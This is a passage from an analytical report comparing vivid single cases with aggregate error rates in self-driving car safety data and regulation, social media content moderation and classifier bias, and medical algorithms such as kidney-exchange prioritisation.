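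The task separates avoiding crashes from avoiding deaths. Suppose an empty self-driving car has a vehicle carrying five people on its left and a vehicle carrying one on its right. In the middle of the lane, it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each vehicle. Moving right might lower the chance of hitting the five to 0.5 in a million and raise the chance of hitting the one to 2 in a million. The total chance of a crash would rise from 2 to 2.5 in a million, but expected deaths would fall from 6 to 4.5 per million trips.

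On average, participants made this trade, placing the car nearer to the vehicle with fewer people in it. The published estimates imply a shift of about nine positions between one passenger against one and five against one. Participants also gave cyclists a little extra room. People who imagined themselves in the self-driving car answered in much the same way, although moving away from the middle raised their own risk of dying. In earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes, people had approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers at all costs. Perhaps people are more willing to accept a tiny risk for the sake of others than to give up their lives.

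The survey has its own weaknesses. Of the 4,104 people who started, only 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part, which made a representative sample more selective. Participants also knew exactly how many people were in each vehicle, which a real car often cannot detect. But the method is useful to both critics and defenders of crash dilemmas, because it asks about everyday driving while still asking how to weigh one person's safety against another's.

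### What reached the rulebook

In 2017 a German government commission published an ethics code for automated driving. Awad and colleagues call it the first official guidance on how such cars should choose in a dilemma. Three of its 20 rules deal directly with unavoidable crashes, and most of the others cover subjects such as liability, data and the handover between car and driver. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the Moral Machine's visitors did. Under Rule 8, no general standard can settle a true choice between one life and another. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, and leaves open whether a car may be programmed to reduce the number of victims.

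Rule 9 rejects one of the public's three strongest preferences. Awad and colleagues did not insist that lawmakers follow the survey, but they warned of a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. The dilemma debate helped decide which questions the commission took up, but popular opinion did not determine how it answered them.

The German Act on Autonomous Driving of 2021 adopted the ban. Hölzer explains that it requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. These conditions are one item in a longer list of technical requirements. Hölzer says current systems cannot weigh people this way, since they do not reliably recognise a person's age,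 gender or social status.

Bonnefon, who had become famous for trolley surveys, chaired an expert group that advised the European Commission and reported in 2020. Only one of the group's 20 recommendations is mainly about dilemmas, and it treats them as a matter of distributing risk fairly. Others deal with road testing, privacy, responsibility and the unequal vulnerability of road users.

International vehicle regulations approach the same crash as an engineering problem. United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a person stays ready to take over. When a collision is imminent, such a car may swerve only if three things are true:

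- swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for other road users;
- it will not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path;
- it will not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, concludes that cars should brake by default. A manufacturer would like that rule because it is simple to build and to defend in court. But it also fits Davnall's argument about tyres, and a car can follow it without knowing who is in the road.

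## Self-driving cars: what road records and regulators' decisions show

When the Moral Machine opened in 2016, its visitors had to imagine a driverless car. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had run its taxis for 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough driving to check which harms occur, and regulators have made enough decisions to check what they respond to.

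Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, about 180 instead of about 1,020. It also estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo bases its injury-crash rate for human drivers on police records from the areas where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways, and divides the number of vehicles in injury crashes by the miles people drove. American drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the rate to include them. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

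The correction for unreported crashes makes little difference to the conclusion. Without it, the rate for human drivers would drop from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The choice of area matters more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a rate of only 1.27 for human drivers in the whole urban area around the city. The IIHS didn't correct for unreported crashes, and central San Francisco is probably much more dangerous than its suburbs, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about Waymo's claim of a 90% reduction there.

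The best outside check is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

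Nearly half of those 64 cars were empty, which left fewer people to injure, but that can't explain the whole difference. A Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent in Waymo's own data.

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion, as Waymo acknowledges. In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles that Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none either.

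Over 271 million miles, the same rate implies about six. At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by then. One died in San Francisco in January 2025, in what NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The other was a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo that September and landed in the path of another car. Even if those were the only deaths, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but simulations of old crashes can't reveal new kinds that robotaxis might cause.

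### Looking for a real trolley case

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines the 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more, somebody crashed into a moving one. Nothing touched the Waymo in two cases, and fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four.

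None of the 78 fits the trolley pattern, and neither do the two most notorious crashes involving other companies, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023.

The nearest thing to a dilemma happened in Phoenix, where a Waymo braked and changed lanes because a dog had run into the road, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Keeling notes that some writers have milder problems like this in mind, such as how hard to brake in ordinary traffic.

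Defenders of trolley cases would also expect none so far. Their illustrative rate was one dilemma in 12 billion miles, and the 78 crashes came from roughly 100 million miles of driving. At that rate, the chance of even one dilemma was below 1%, and ruling the rate out would take about 36 billion miles without a case. The record is evidence against the view that such crashes are common, because if they happened once in 30 million miles, the review would very probably have found at least one. However, the company writes these reports, and they describe how vehicles moved rather than what the software calculated, so a choice between two victims could go unrecorded.

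### Which pedestrians the cars detect

Crash records show much less about whether self-driving cars harm some groups more than others. Waymo breaks down its results by city and type of road user, but not by the age or skin colour of the people hurt. Its cars were in only seven crashes that injured pedestrians, so even a full breakdown could not show whether one group faced twice the risk of another.

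Researchers have instead tested detection software on photographs. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images, with 20,115 labels for age and 3,513 for skin tone. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. An early version of the paper, from 2023, also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between people with lighter and darker skin, but the later version emphasized age.

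These were research models working from camera images, and none was in commercial use. Waymo's cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and they can track a person over time. The tests therefore identify a plausible danger, especially to children, but they did not measure it in any robotaxi fleet.

Lighting is a similar problem. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may see less well at night, or they may do more of their driving then than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no separate mileage figures for day and night.

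### What made regulators act

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented what its car did. An Uber test car with a safety driver had earlier killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Teoh and colleagues judge that these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

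Outsiders could not check whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous overall than human drivers, because Cruise didn't publish the necessary mileage data. A single terrible crash is bound to carry more weight when nobody can calculate a crash rate.

The Cruise case may also have taught the industry too narrow a lesson. In November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the car stopped on his foot. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that the Cruise case may have led Waymo to make its cars more reluctant to move after a crash. If so, Waymo made the mistake Schauer feared, which is to let one memorable case shape a general rule.

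The next major dispute in San Francisco was about traffic. More than 100,000 people came to the city for fireworks on 4 July 2026, and dozens of Waymos got stuck in the streets. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that some ran out of battery and needed towing. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for tougher rules, citing reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency staff had failed, as well as a power cut the previous December when Waymos had added to the congestion. The robotaxis were not the only problem on 4 July, however. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) links to a report that the city's own transit agency had apologised for failures that day.

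Later that month Lurie backed a federal bill by Congressman Kevin Mullin. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, points out that this was a notable change for a mayor who had promoted Waymo's growth. The bill followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through crime scenes and got in the way of firefighters and paramedics. It would require companies to have standard emergency plans and a 24-hour hotline, and would let authorities set digital boundaries to keep cars away from an emergency. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, reports that Waymo supported the bill.

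California took stronger action on 11 November, when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in the other states too.

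A video of the second incident had spread widely, but the department imposed the ban because a fault had recurred. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because they might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Federal regulators have also pursued a less famous fault, in which Waymos pass stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after the company said it had fixed the software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

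| Event | People hurt | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | One, seriously | California suspends driverless permits |
| Waymo hits a child near a school, January 2026 | One, with minor injuries | Federal investigation |
| Waymos pass stopped school buses | None reported | Federal review of whether a recall worked |
| San Francisco gridlock, July 2026 | None reported | Mayor seeks state rules and backs a federal bill |
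| Waymos enter a freeway construction zone, 2026 | None, according to Waymo | California bans Waymo from freeways |

How strongly regulators respond has little to do with how many people are hurt. The fatal crashes don't appear to have led to any new rules, probably because other people's driving caused them. The same is true of an August 2026 death in Dallas, where a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026).

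When the IIHS study came out in July, the head of an association of state highway safety offices said that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not "a single viral video" (quoted by Smart Cities Dive). That is good advice about city streets, but the Waymo and IIHS comparisons both leave out freeways, so the 82% figure can't settle whether California was right to ban Waymo from them. The lack of injuries isn't very reassuring, since a car in a closed lane can easily kill a road worker. The ban could still do harm if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often, but the freeway data needed to check this don't exist yet.

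### Failures that involve a whole fleet

The main events of 2026 were vivid, but they were failures of a fleet, whereas a trolley case involves a single car. In San Francisco, dozens of cars with the same software got stuck at once. That many stationary taxis among holiday crowds can block an ambulance. This is a structural harm because the danger came from how the fleet, the crowds and the city's emergency arrangements interacted.

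A larger failure of this kind happened in Wuhan in early April, when robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over the city, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that the stoppage seems to have caused several crashes. China's government doesn't release crash data for robotaxis, so outsiders might never have learned of the problem if the breakdown had been less conspicuous.

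Even good crash statistics can miss structural harm, such as a fire engine arriving late. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out any crash in which nothing touches its car, including one near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain.

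The striking events drew officials' attention to a systemic harm, whereas critics of edge cases say such events keep attention away from systemic harms. They also didn't lead to rules about whom a car should hit. The American measures deal with permits, recalls, emergency plans and where robotaxis may drive. A California rule that took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the gridlock, lets police cite the companies for traffic violations. These regulators may have spent time on crash dilemmas, but the measures don't address them.

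Less dramatic problems have seen less progress. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, or nearly half, and are only 48% below the human benchmark. Other drivers usually cause them, but a robotaxi that stops unexpectedly can contribute, and none of the 2026 measures sets a standard for how these cars should brake. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, so that researchers can compare fleets without waiting for a disaster. In 2025, Mullin introduced a bill to make companies publish more safety data, including when their cars stop unexpectedly or block emergency crews.

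## Content moderation: single hard cases and error rates at scale

Large social media companies remove millions of posts a day, too many for anyone to check them all, whereas one person could read every report of an injury crash involving a Waymo. People who want to know how well these companies moderate content either examine a few decisions closely or measure error rates across all of them. Legal scholars have disagreed for years about whether examining individual decisions hinders measuring error rates.

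### From upload to appeal

*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick, 2023) describes a mostly automatic process. When someone uploads a picture or video, software computes a *hash*, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of banned material. A match can block the upload before anyone sees it. For new material, companies use *classifiers*, models trained on posts that people have labelled to estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. Typically the software removes posts that score very high and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. Reviewers also check posts that users report.

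The company chooses the score at which removal becomes automatic. Lowering this threshold catches more abuse but also removes more innocent posts. Unless the classifier is perfect, any threshold will miss some abuse or remove some innocent posts.

Human review can have large consequences too. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account that had never posted anything except its profile picture, which showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. Two users reported the account for hateful conduct. A reviewer decided that the picture broke a different rule, on dangerous organisations, and Meta, which owns Instagram, permanently disabled the account.

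A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can go to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up in 2020 and pays for through a trust. Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body.

### The napalm photograph and the Board's docket

The best-known moderation mistake happened in 2016, before the Board existed. Facebook removed a post by the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland that included the 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. The company applied its ban on child nudity, and later removed the picture from the Facebook pages of the newspaper *Aftenposten* and Norway's prime minister. *Aftenposten*'s editor published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on the paper's front page, and Facebook reversed its decision.

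Within weeks, the case led Facebook to announce a general rule that it would leave up more posts of public importance even if they broke its standards. But Meta recorded only 68 uses of this newsworthiness exception in the year to June 2022, and the exception does not help someone whose holiday photo triggers a nudity classifier.

Meta's Oversight Board was supposed to make the handling of hard cases more orderly. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. For 31 of those decisions it published only a summary, which it does when Meta reverses its original decision after the Board has picked the case.

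The Board selects cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's rules. It attaches recommendations to its rulings, but only the rulings bind Meta. By December 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The Board says Meta has carried out, started on or was already doing 74% of what it recommended. That figure is generous, since published information demonstrates full implementation of only 60 of the 317 recommendations the Board had made by August 2025.

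Some of those changes affected many people. In 2022 the Board considered a post about the sexual assault of a woman in India and asked Meta to allow such material when users share it to raise awareness. In the three months from December 2024, Meta identified more than 15,000 posts that met the new criteria, some of which it would previously have taken down. A separate advisory opinion dealt with the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", which had caused more removals than any other word. After Meta relaxed its rule on the word, the number of widely viewed posts containing it rose by 19.5%. The Board compared two periods without a control group, so events in the Middle East may account for part of the rise.

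### Douek's argument

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks it is a mistake to judge platforms by their decisions on individual posts. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) describes a "stylized picture" in which moderation resembles a court system: a company writes rules, moderators apply them to one post after another, and users appeal to a higher level. Lawmakers who believe in this picture try to make companies accountable by giving users more notice, reasons and appeals, which Douek calls "accountability theatre".

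In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, Douek guessed that Facebook had taken down something like 300,000 posts since they started talking. At that scale some decisions were bound to be wrong, so a company should decide which errors it prefers. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and ended up removing posts by volunteers who were sewing them. It could have let more counterfeit masks through or blocked more volunteers, but it couldn't judge every post correctly. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes platforms as moving from treating each post as a near-absolute right to balancing interests across the system.

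Douek also points to decisions that no appeal will reach, because companies make them before anyone writes the post. These decisions include how far to amplify material that gets a strong reaction, which fact-checkers to rely on and in which languages, and when to share data with governments. A company may remove a network of fake accounts because of how they act together, and someone who examines only one of their posts will find nothing wrong with it and conclude that the company made a mistake.

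Appeals also depend on who chooses to complain. In one quarter, the Board received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. Facebook was surely not 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts, so a system that learns from appeals will learn mostly about wrongful removals. Appeals were also uneven by region in 2024, when a third came from the United States and Canada and 3% came from sub-Saharan Africa.

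Douek thinks single errors can be useful signs of a failure in the system, but correcting them one by one leaves the cause in place. According to Jotwell's review of the article, a moderator can restore a post without fixing the problems of training and design. Douek's remedies include yearly moderation plans, quality checks and audits, with a public agency to enforce them.

### What single cases are good for

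Douek had used Klonick's work as an example of the court-like picture. Klonick replied that understanding a system still requires accurate knowledge of its parts. Klonick accepts that appeals often come too late and offer too little, and that single decisions are poor evidence of what happens across a platform. But users and campaigners fought hard for notice, reasons and appeals, and Klonick fears that treating the two approaches as rivals will endanger these protections.

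Measuring a rate of wrongful removals requires first deciding which removals are wrongful, and individual cases can change that decision. Until Facebook had to defend its treatment of the napalm photograph, a reviewer who deleted it was following the rule, and an audit would have counted the deletion as correct. A published ruling also gives reasons that other people can dispute and restores the complainant's post, which an error rate can't do.

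An extreme case can also lead engineers to a general fix. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook added the video's hash to its database, but users altered copies slightly so that the hashes no longer matched. Teams worked around the clock to remove the copies and, by Klonick's account, eventually built a new system of hashing and behavioural detection that resisted these alterations. Similarly, in one of the Board's first cases, Instagram's nudity software had removed pictures from a Brazilian breast cancer campaign, and the Board asked for the classifier to be made better at detecting text in images.

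Klonick has the stronger argument about crowding out. Douek blames scholarship for lawmakers' interest in individual rights, but Klonick finds no evidence for this in Douek's article and thinks the press and the lawmakers themselves are more likely causes. *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* cites a more specific worry, that the Board amounts to "pre-emptive self-regulation", which holds back proper regulation of platforms. If the Board was meant to do this, it failed in the EU, which adopted a sweeping law on platforms two years after the Board began. The United States has no comparable law, but it had none before the Board either.

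Douek is more convincing about the limits of cases as evidence. In October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches and critics alleged suppression. Either could take down one account, so to tell them apart an investigator would need to know the rate at which the same thing happened to accounts with other politics.

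### A classifier that is 99.9% accurate

In a hypothetical example, a classifier reviews 100 million posts a day, and 100,000 of them (0.1%) break the rules. It misses 10% of those (its *false-negative rate*) and removes 0.1% of the posts that break no rule (its *false-positive rate*).

Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day, of which 100,000 violate its rules, and its classifier removes 90% of the violating posts and 0.1% of the innocent ones. Each day it removes 90,000 violating posts, leaves up 10,000, and wrongly removes 99,900 innocent posts. The classifier is right about 99.89% of all posts, yet more than half of its removals are mistakes, because innocent posts outnumber violating ones by 999 to one. The platform wrongly removes about 69 posts a minute, which is more than the number of decisions the Oversight Board issued in all of 2024.

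Real platforms may do better than the invented classifier. In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes. To match the two-in-ten figure, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%. Meta also announced then that it would stop scanning automatically for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. Zuckerberg admitted that the company would catch less bad material as a result. Meta was choosing between kinds of error, as Douek describes, and an appeal about a single post could not have decided that choice.

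Now suppose a tenth of the posts are in one dialect, and its speakers break the rules as often as everyone else. The table compares three versions of the classifier.

| Version | Innocent dialect posts removed per day | Other innocent posts removed per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same false-positive rate for everyone | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Rate doubled for the dialect | 19,980 | 89,910 | 109,890 |
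| Dialect rate twice the others', total unchanged | 18,164 | 81,736 | 99,900 |

In the second version, dialect speakers write 10% of the posts but suffer 18% of the wrongful removals. Someone who writes ten innocent posts a day in the dialect loses about seven a year instead of four, which matters if repeated violations lead to a ban. The platform's overall accuracy falls only from 99.89% to 99.88%.

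The third version has the same overall accuracy as the first, so a report that gives only the total would show no change, even though the company has made the classifier slightly better for most users and much worse for the dialect. If the classifier also misses twice as much abuse in the dialect, 2,000 violating dialect posts a day stay up instead of 1,000, and most of their readers will be people who speak it.

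An overall error rate can therefore miss a harm that falls mainly on one group. To find it, someone has to think of measuring that group's error rate separately, and often they do so because a member of the group complained.

### Whose posts come down by mistake

The doubled rate in the example is plausible. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Maarten Sap and co-authors (2019) studied widely used collections of tweets labelled by people for hate speech and offensive language. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. One classifier flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect, compared with 9% of those in language the researchers associated with white users.

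The bias came from the labels. Workers who rated tweets without context mistook ordinary expressions in the dialect for insults, and the software learned to do the same. Raters called fewer tweets offensive when Sap and co-authors told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. The 46% is also uncertain, because the study used the same kind of labels to decide which tweets were inoffensive. If raters wrongly marked some harmless tweets as offensive, the classifier made more mistakes than the figure includes.

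These research classifiers predate large language models, but newer systems make some of the same errors. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), David Hartmann and co-authors sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The services often treated the mere name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. They removed too many posts that answered hate speech or reclaimed a slur. They also missed hatred expressed in coded language, especially against LGBT people, so the same groups that lost more of their own posts were also less protected from hate speech.

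Switching models can also change which groups' posts are moderated least accurately. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems' ratings of how hateful the same sentence was differed widely, and differed more for some groups than for others. Artificial sentences allow a clean comparison but give little evidence of how often such posts occur. The models tested are also old now. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules more accurately. These systems may well be more accurate on average, but average accuracy can improve while accuracy for one group's posts gets worse.

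Platforms have long neglected languages with little training data. *Problem of Platform Knowledge* recounts that during the violence against the Rohingya, civil society groups in Myanmar complained to Zuckerberg that they knew of no Burmese-speaking Facebook staff they could alert. Facebook in effect waited for someone to report the danger in English. Its software also had trouble with the way many people in Myanmar encoded Burmese text.

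Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, which found in 2022 that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It had also sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect.

More data would help only up to a point. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Farhana Shahid and co-authors interviewed 22 experts who work on detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The experts complained that companies keep user data to themselves and invest little in markets that earn them little. They also said that methods designed around English work poorly for languages that build long words from many parts, and for sentences that mix languages. If the experts are right, the errors are a structural harm as well as a distributional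 one, because ordinary business decisions keep producing them.

Four appeals led the Oversight Board to find that Meta's systems had failed to safeguard independent journalism in Somaliland, but those appeals can't show how many other journalists lost posts without appealing.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, combines both approaches. When a platform removes a post, users get the rights that Douek doubts: a statement of reasons, six months to complain, and access to independent dispute bodies. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess each year the risks their design and moderation create for fundamental rights, elections and public health, reduce those risks, and pay for outside audits. Douek told Hendrix that the law included some thinking about systems but that she expected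 its individual rights to be "very illusory", though Klonick thinks Douek gave the law too little credit.

People do use the dispute bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. According to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), from April 2025 to March 2026 it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the disputes in which it could review the content. It overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up.

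This doesn't mean that platforms get more than half of their decisions wrong, because people mostly dispute decisions that look wrong to them. Suppose that on the invented platform, 1% of users appeal after a wrongful removal and 0.5% after a justified one. About 69% of appeals would then succeed, even though the classifier judges 99.9% of posts correctly. But the centre's figures complicate Douek's point about who complains. If the 59% average covers only disputes about removals and about posts left up, well over half were about posts left up. The 20-to-1 imbalance may be partly due to how the Board took appeals in its early days.

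Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, which now holds billions of them. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Amaury Trujillo and co-authors analysed all 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The platforms differed greatly in what they removed and how much they automated, and many entries were inconsistent with each other or with the platforms' own reports. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies.

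Even if its entries were perfect, researchers could learn little from the database about unequal errors. It records what platforms removed or restricted, so it leaves out the abuse they missed. It doesn't contain the posts, so a researcher can't check whether a removal was right, and it doesn't identify each writer's dialect or ethnicity. In the invented example, it would list the 189,900 removals but not show which 99,900 were mistakes.

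EU law requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation for each official EU language. A company therefore can't conceal poor results in Maltese by averaging them with good results in German. But the rule doesn't cover Arabic, Turkish or Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak, or any dialect. It also gives platforms considerable freedom in how they measure accuracy.

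When the platforms published their first risk assessments in late 2024, a coalition of European civil society groups found that they focused on users' harmful posts and contained much less about the platforms' own design, such as the systems that recommend posts. As Douek might have predicted, a duty to consider systems had partly turned back into a list of bad content. Before the law passed, Keller (2022) had raised a different doubt in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, that the law tried to make messy human behaviour as calculable as factory work. Klonick likewise warns that more reporting can produce more performative behaviour, citing research in which factory workers under closer observation became better at hiding what they did.

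Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act has concentrated on design and transparency. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly hard to report illegal content and didn't let users explain their appeals properly. That December it issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for selling blue check marks that misled users about who was verified, keeping a deficient archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to data. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling and automatic playback were addictive. The EU dealt with AI "nudification" apps, a more lurid subject, through a separate ban in its AI Act.

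None of these actions depended on one notorious post, which is some evidence that a regulator can act on more than individual hard cases. They also did not concern classifiers that work worse for one group than for another. The decision against X may help indirectly, because outside researchers need platform data to find such classifiers.

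## Medical AI: headline cases, audits and trials

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers can check a medical algorithm's mistakes more fully than outsiders can check a social network's. Medicine also has dilemmas as stark as any crash scenario. A hospital may have one free ventilator and two patients who need it, and there are never enough kidneys for everyone on the waiting list. When software helps choose between patients, somebody has to decide which patients it will prioritize.

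### Breaking ties for a kidney

Some patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but isn't a medical match. A *kidney exchange* lets these patients swap donors. If Ann's donor suits Ben and Ben's donor suits Ann, both patients can have a transplant. Swaps can also involve more than two patient-donor pairs. Exchanges in several countries use algorithms to find the best set of swaps, and committees often set the algorithms' priorities ad hoc.

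Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried using surveys to set patient priorities for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They asked 100 people online which features of a patient should count, and the most common answers were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, while the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 6%.

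Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer patient i to patient j is

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The favourite scored 1 and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.24, so the model predicts that people would choose the favourite between the two about 81% of the time. Respondents never judged whether one favoured patient should come before two others, so the algorithm first finds the largest possible number of matches and uses the scores only to choose between sets of trades that reach that number.

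In simulations of five years of trading, about 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, the most popular type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least popular type. Almost all of this effect was on pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, so a 70-year-old drinker with an easily matched blood type lost very little.

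The researchers found this distributional effect by putting people's survey answers into a working algorithm and counting who gained and lost, which the Moral Machine did not do. The survey alone could not have revealed it. They call the work a proof of concept and don't recommend using their scores on real patients. A tie-breaking rule barely changes how many people get a kidney. The simulation assumes that half of all matches fall through before surgery, for reasons such as late medical problems and surgeons rejecting the organ. Preventing some of those failures might help more patients than any agreement about whom to favour.

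Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses the complaints. Like the case of the simulated agent with a bucket over its head, a transcript of one case of bad advice shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is. It also can't show whether the same person would have done better using a search engine or waiting three weeks for a doctor.

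### Cost instead of illness

The best-known audit of a medical algorithm examined software that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. This disparity arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was.

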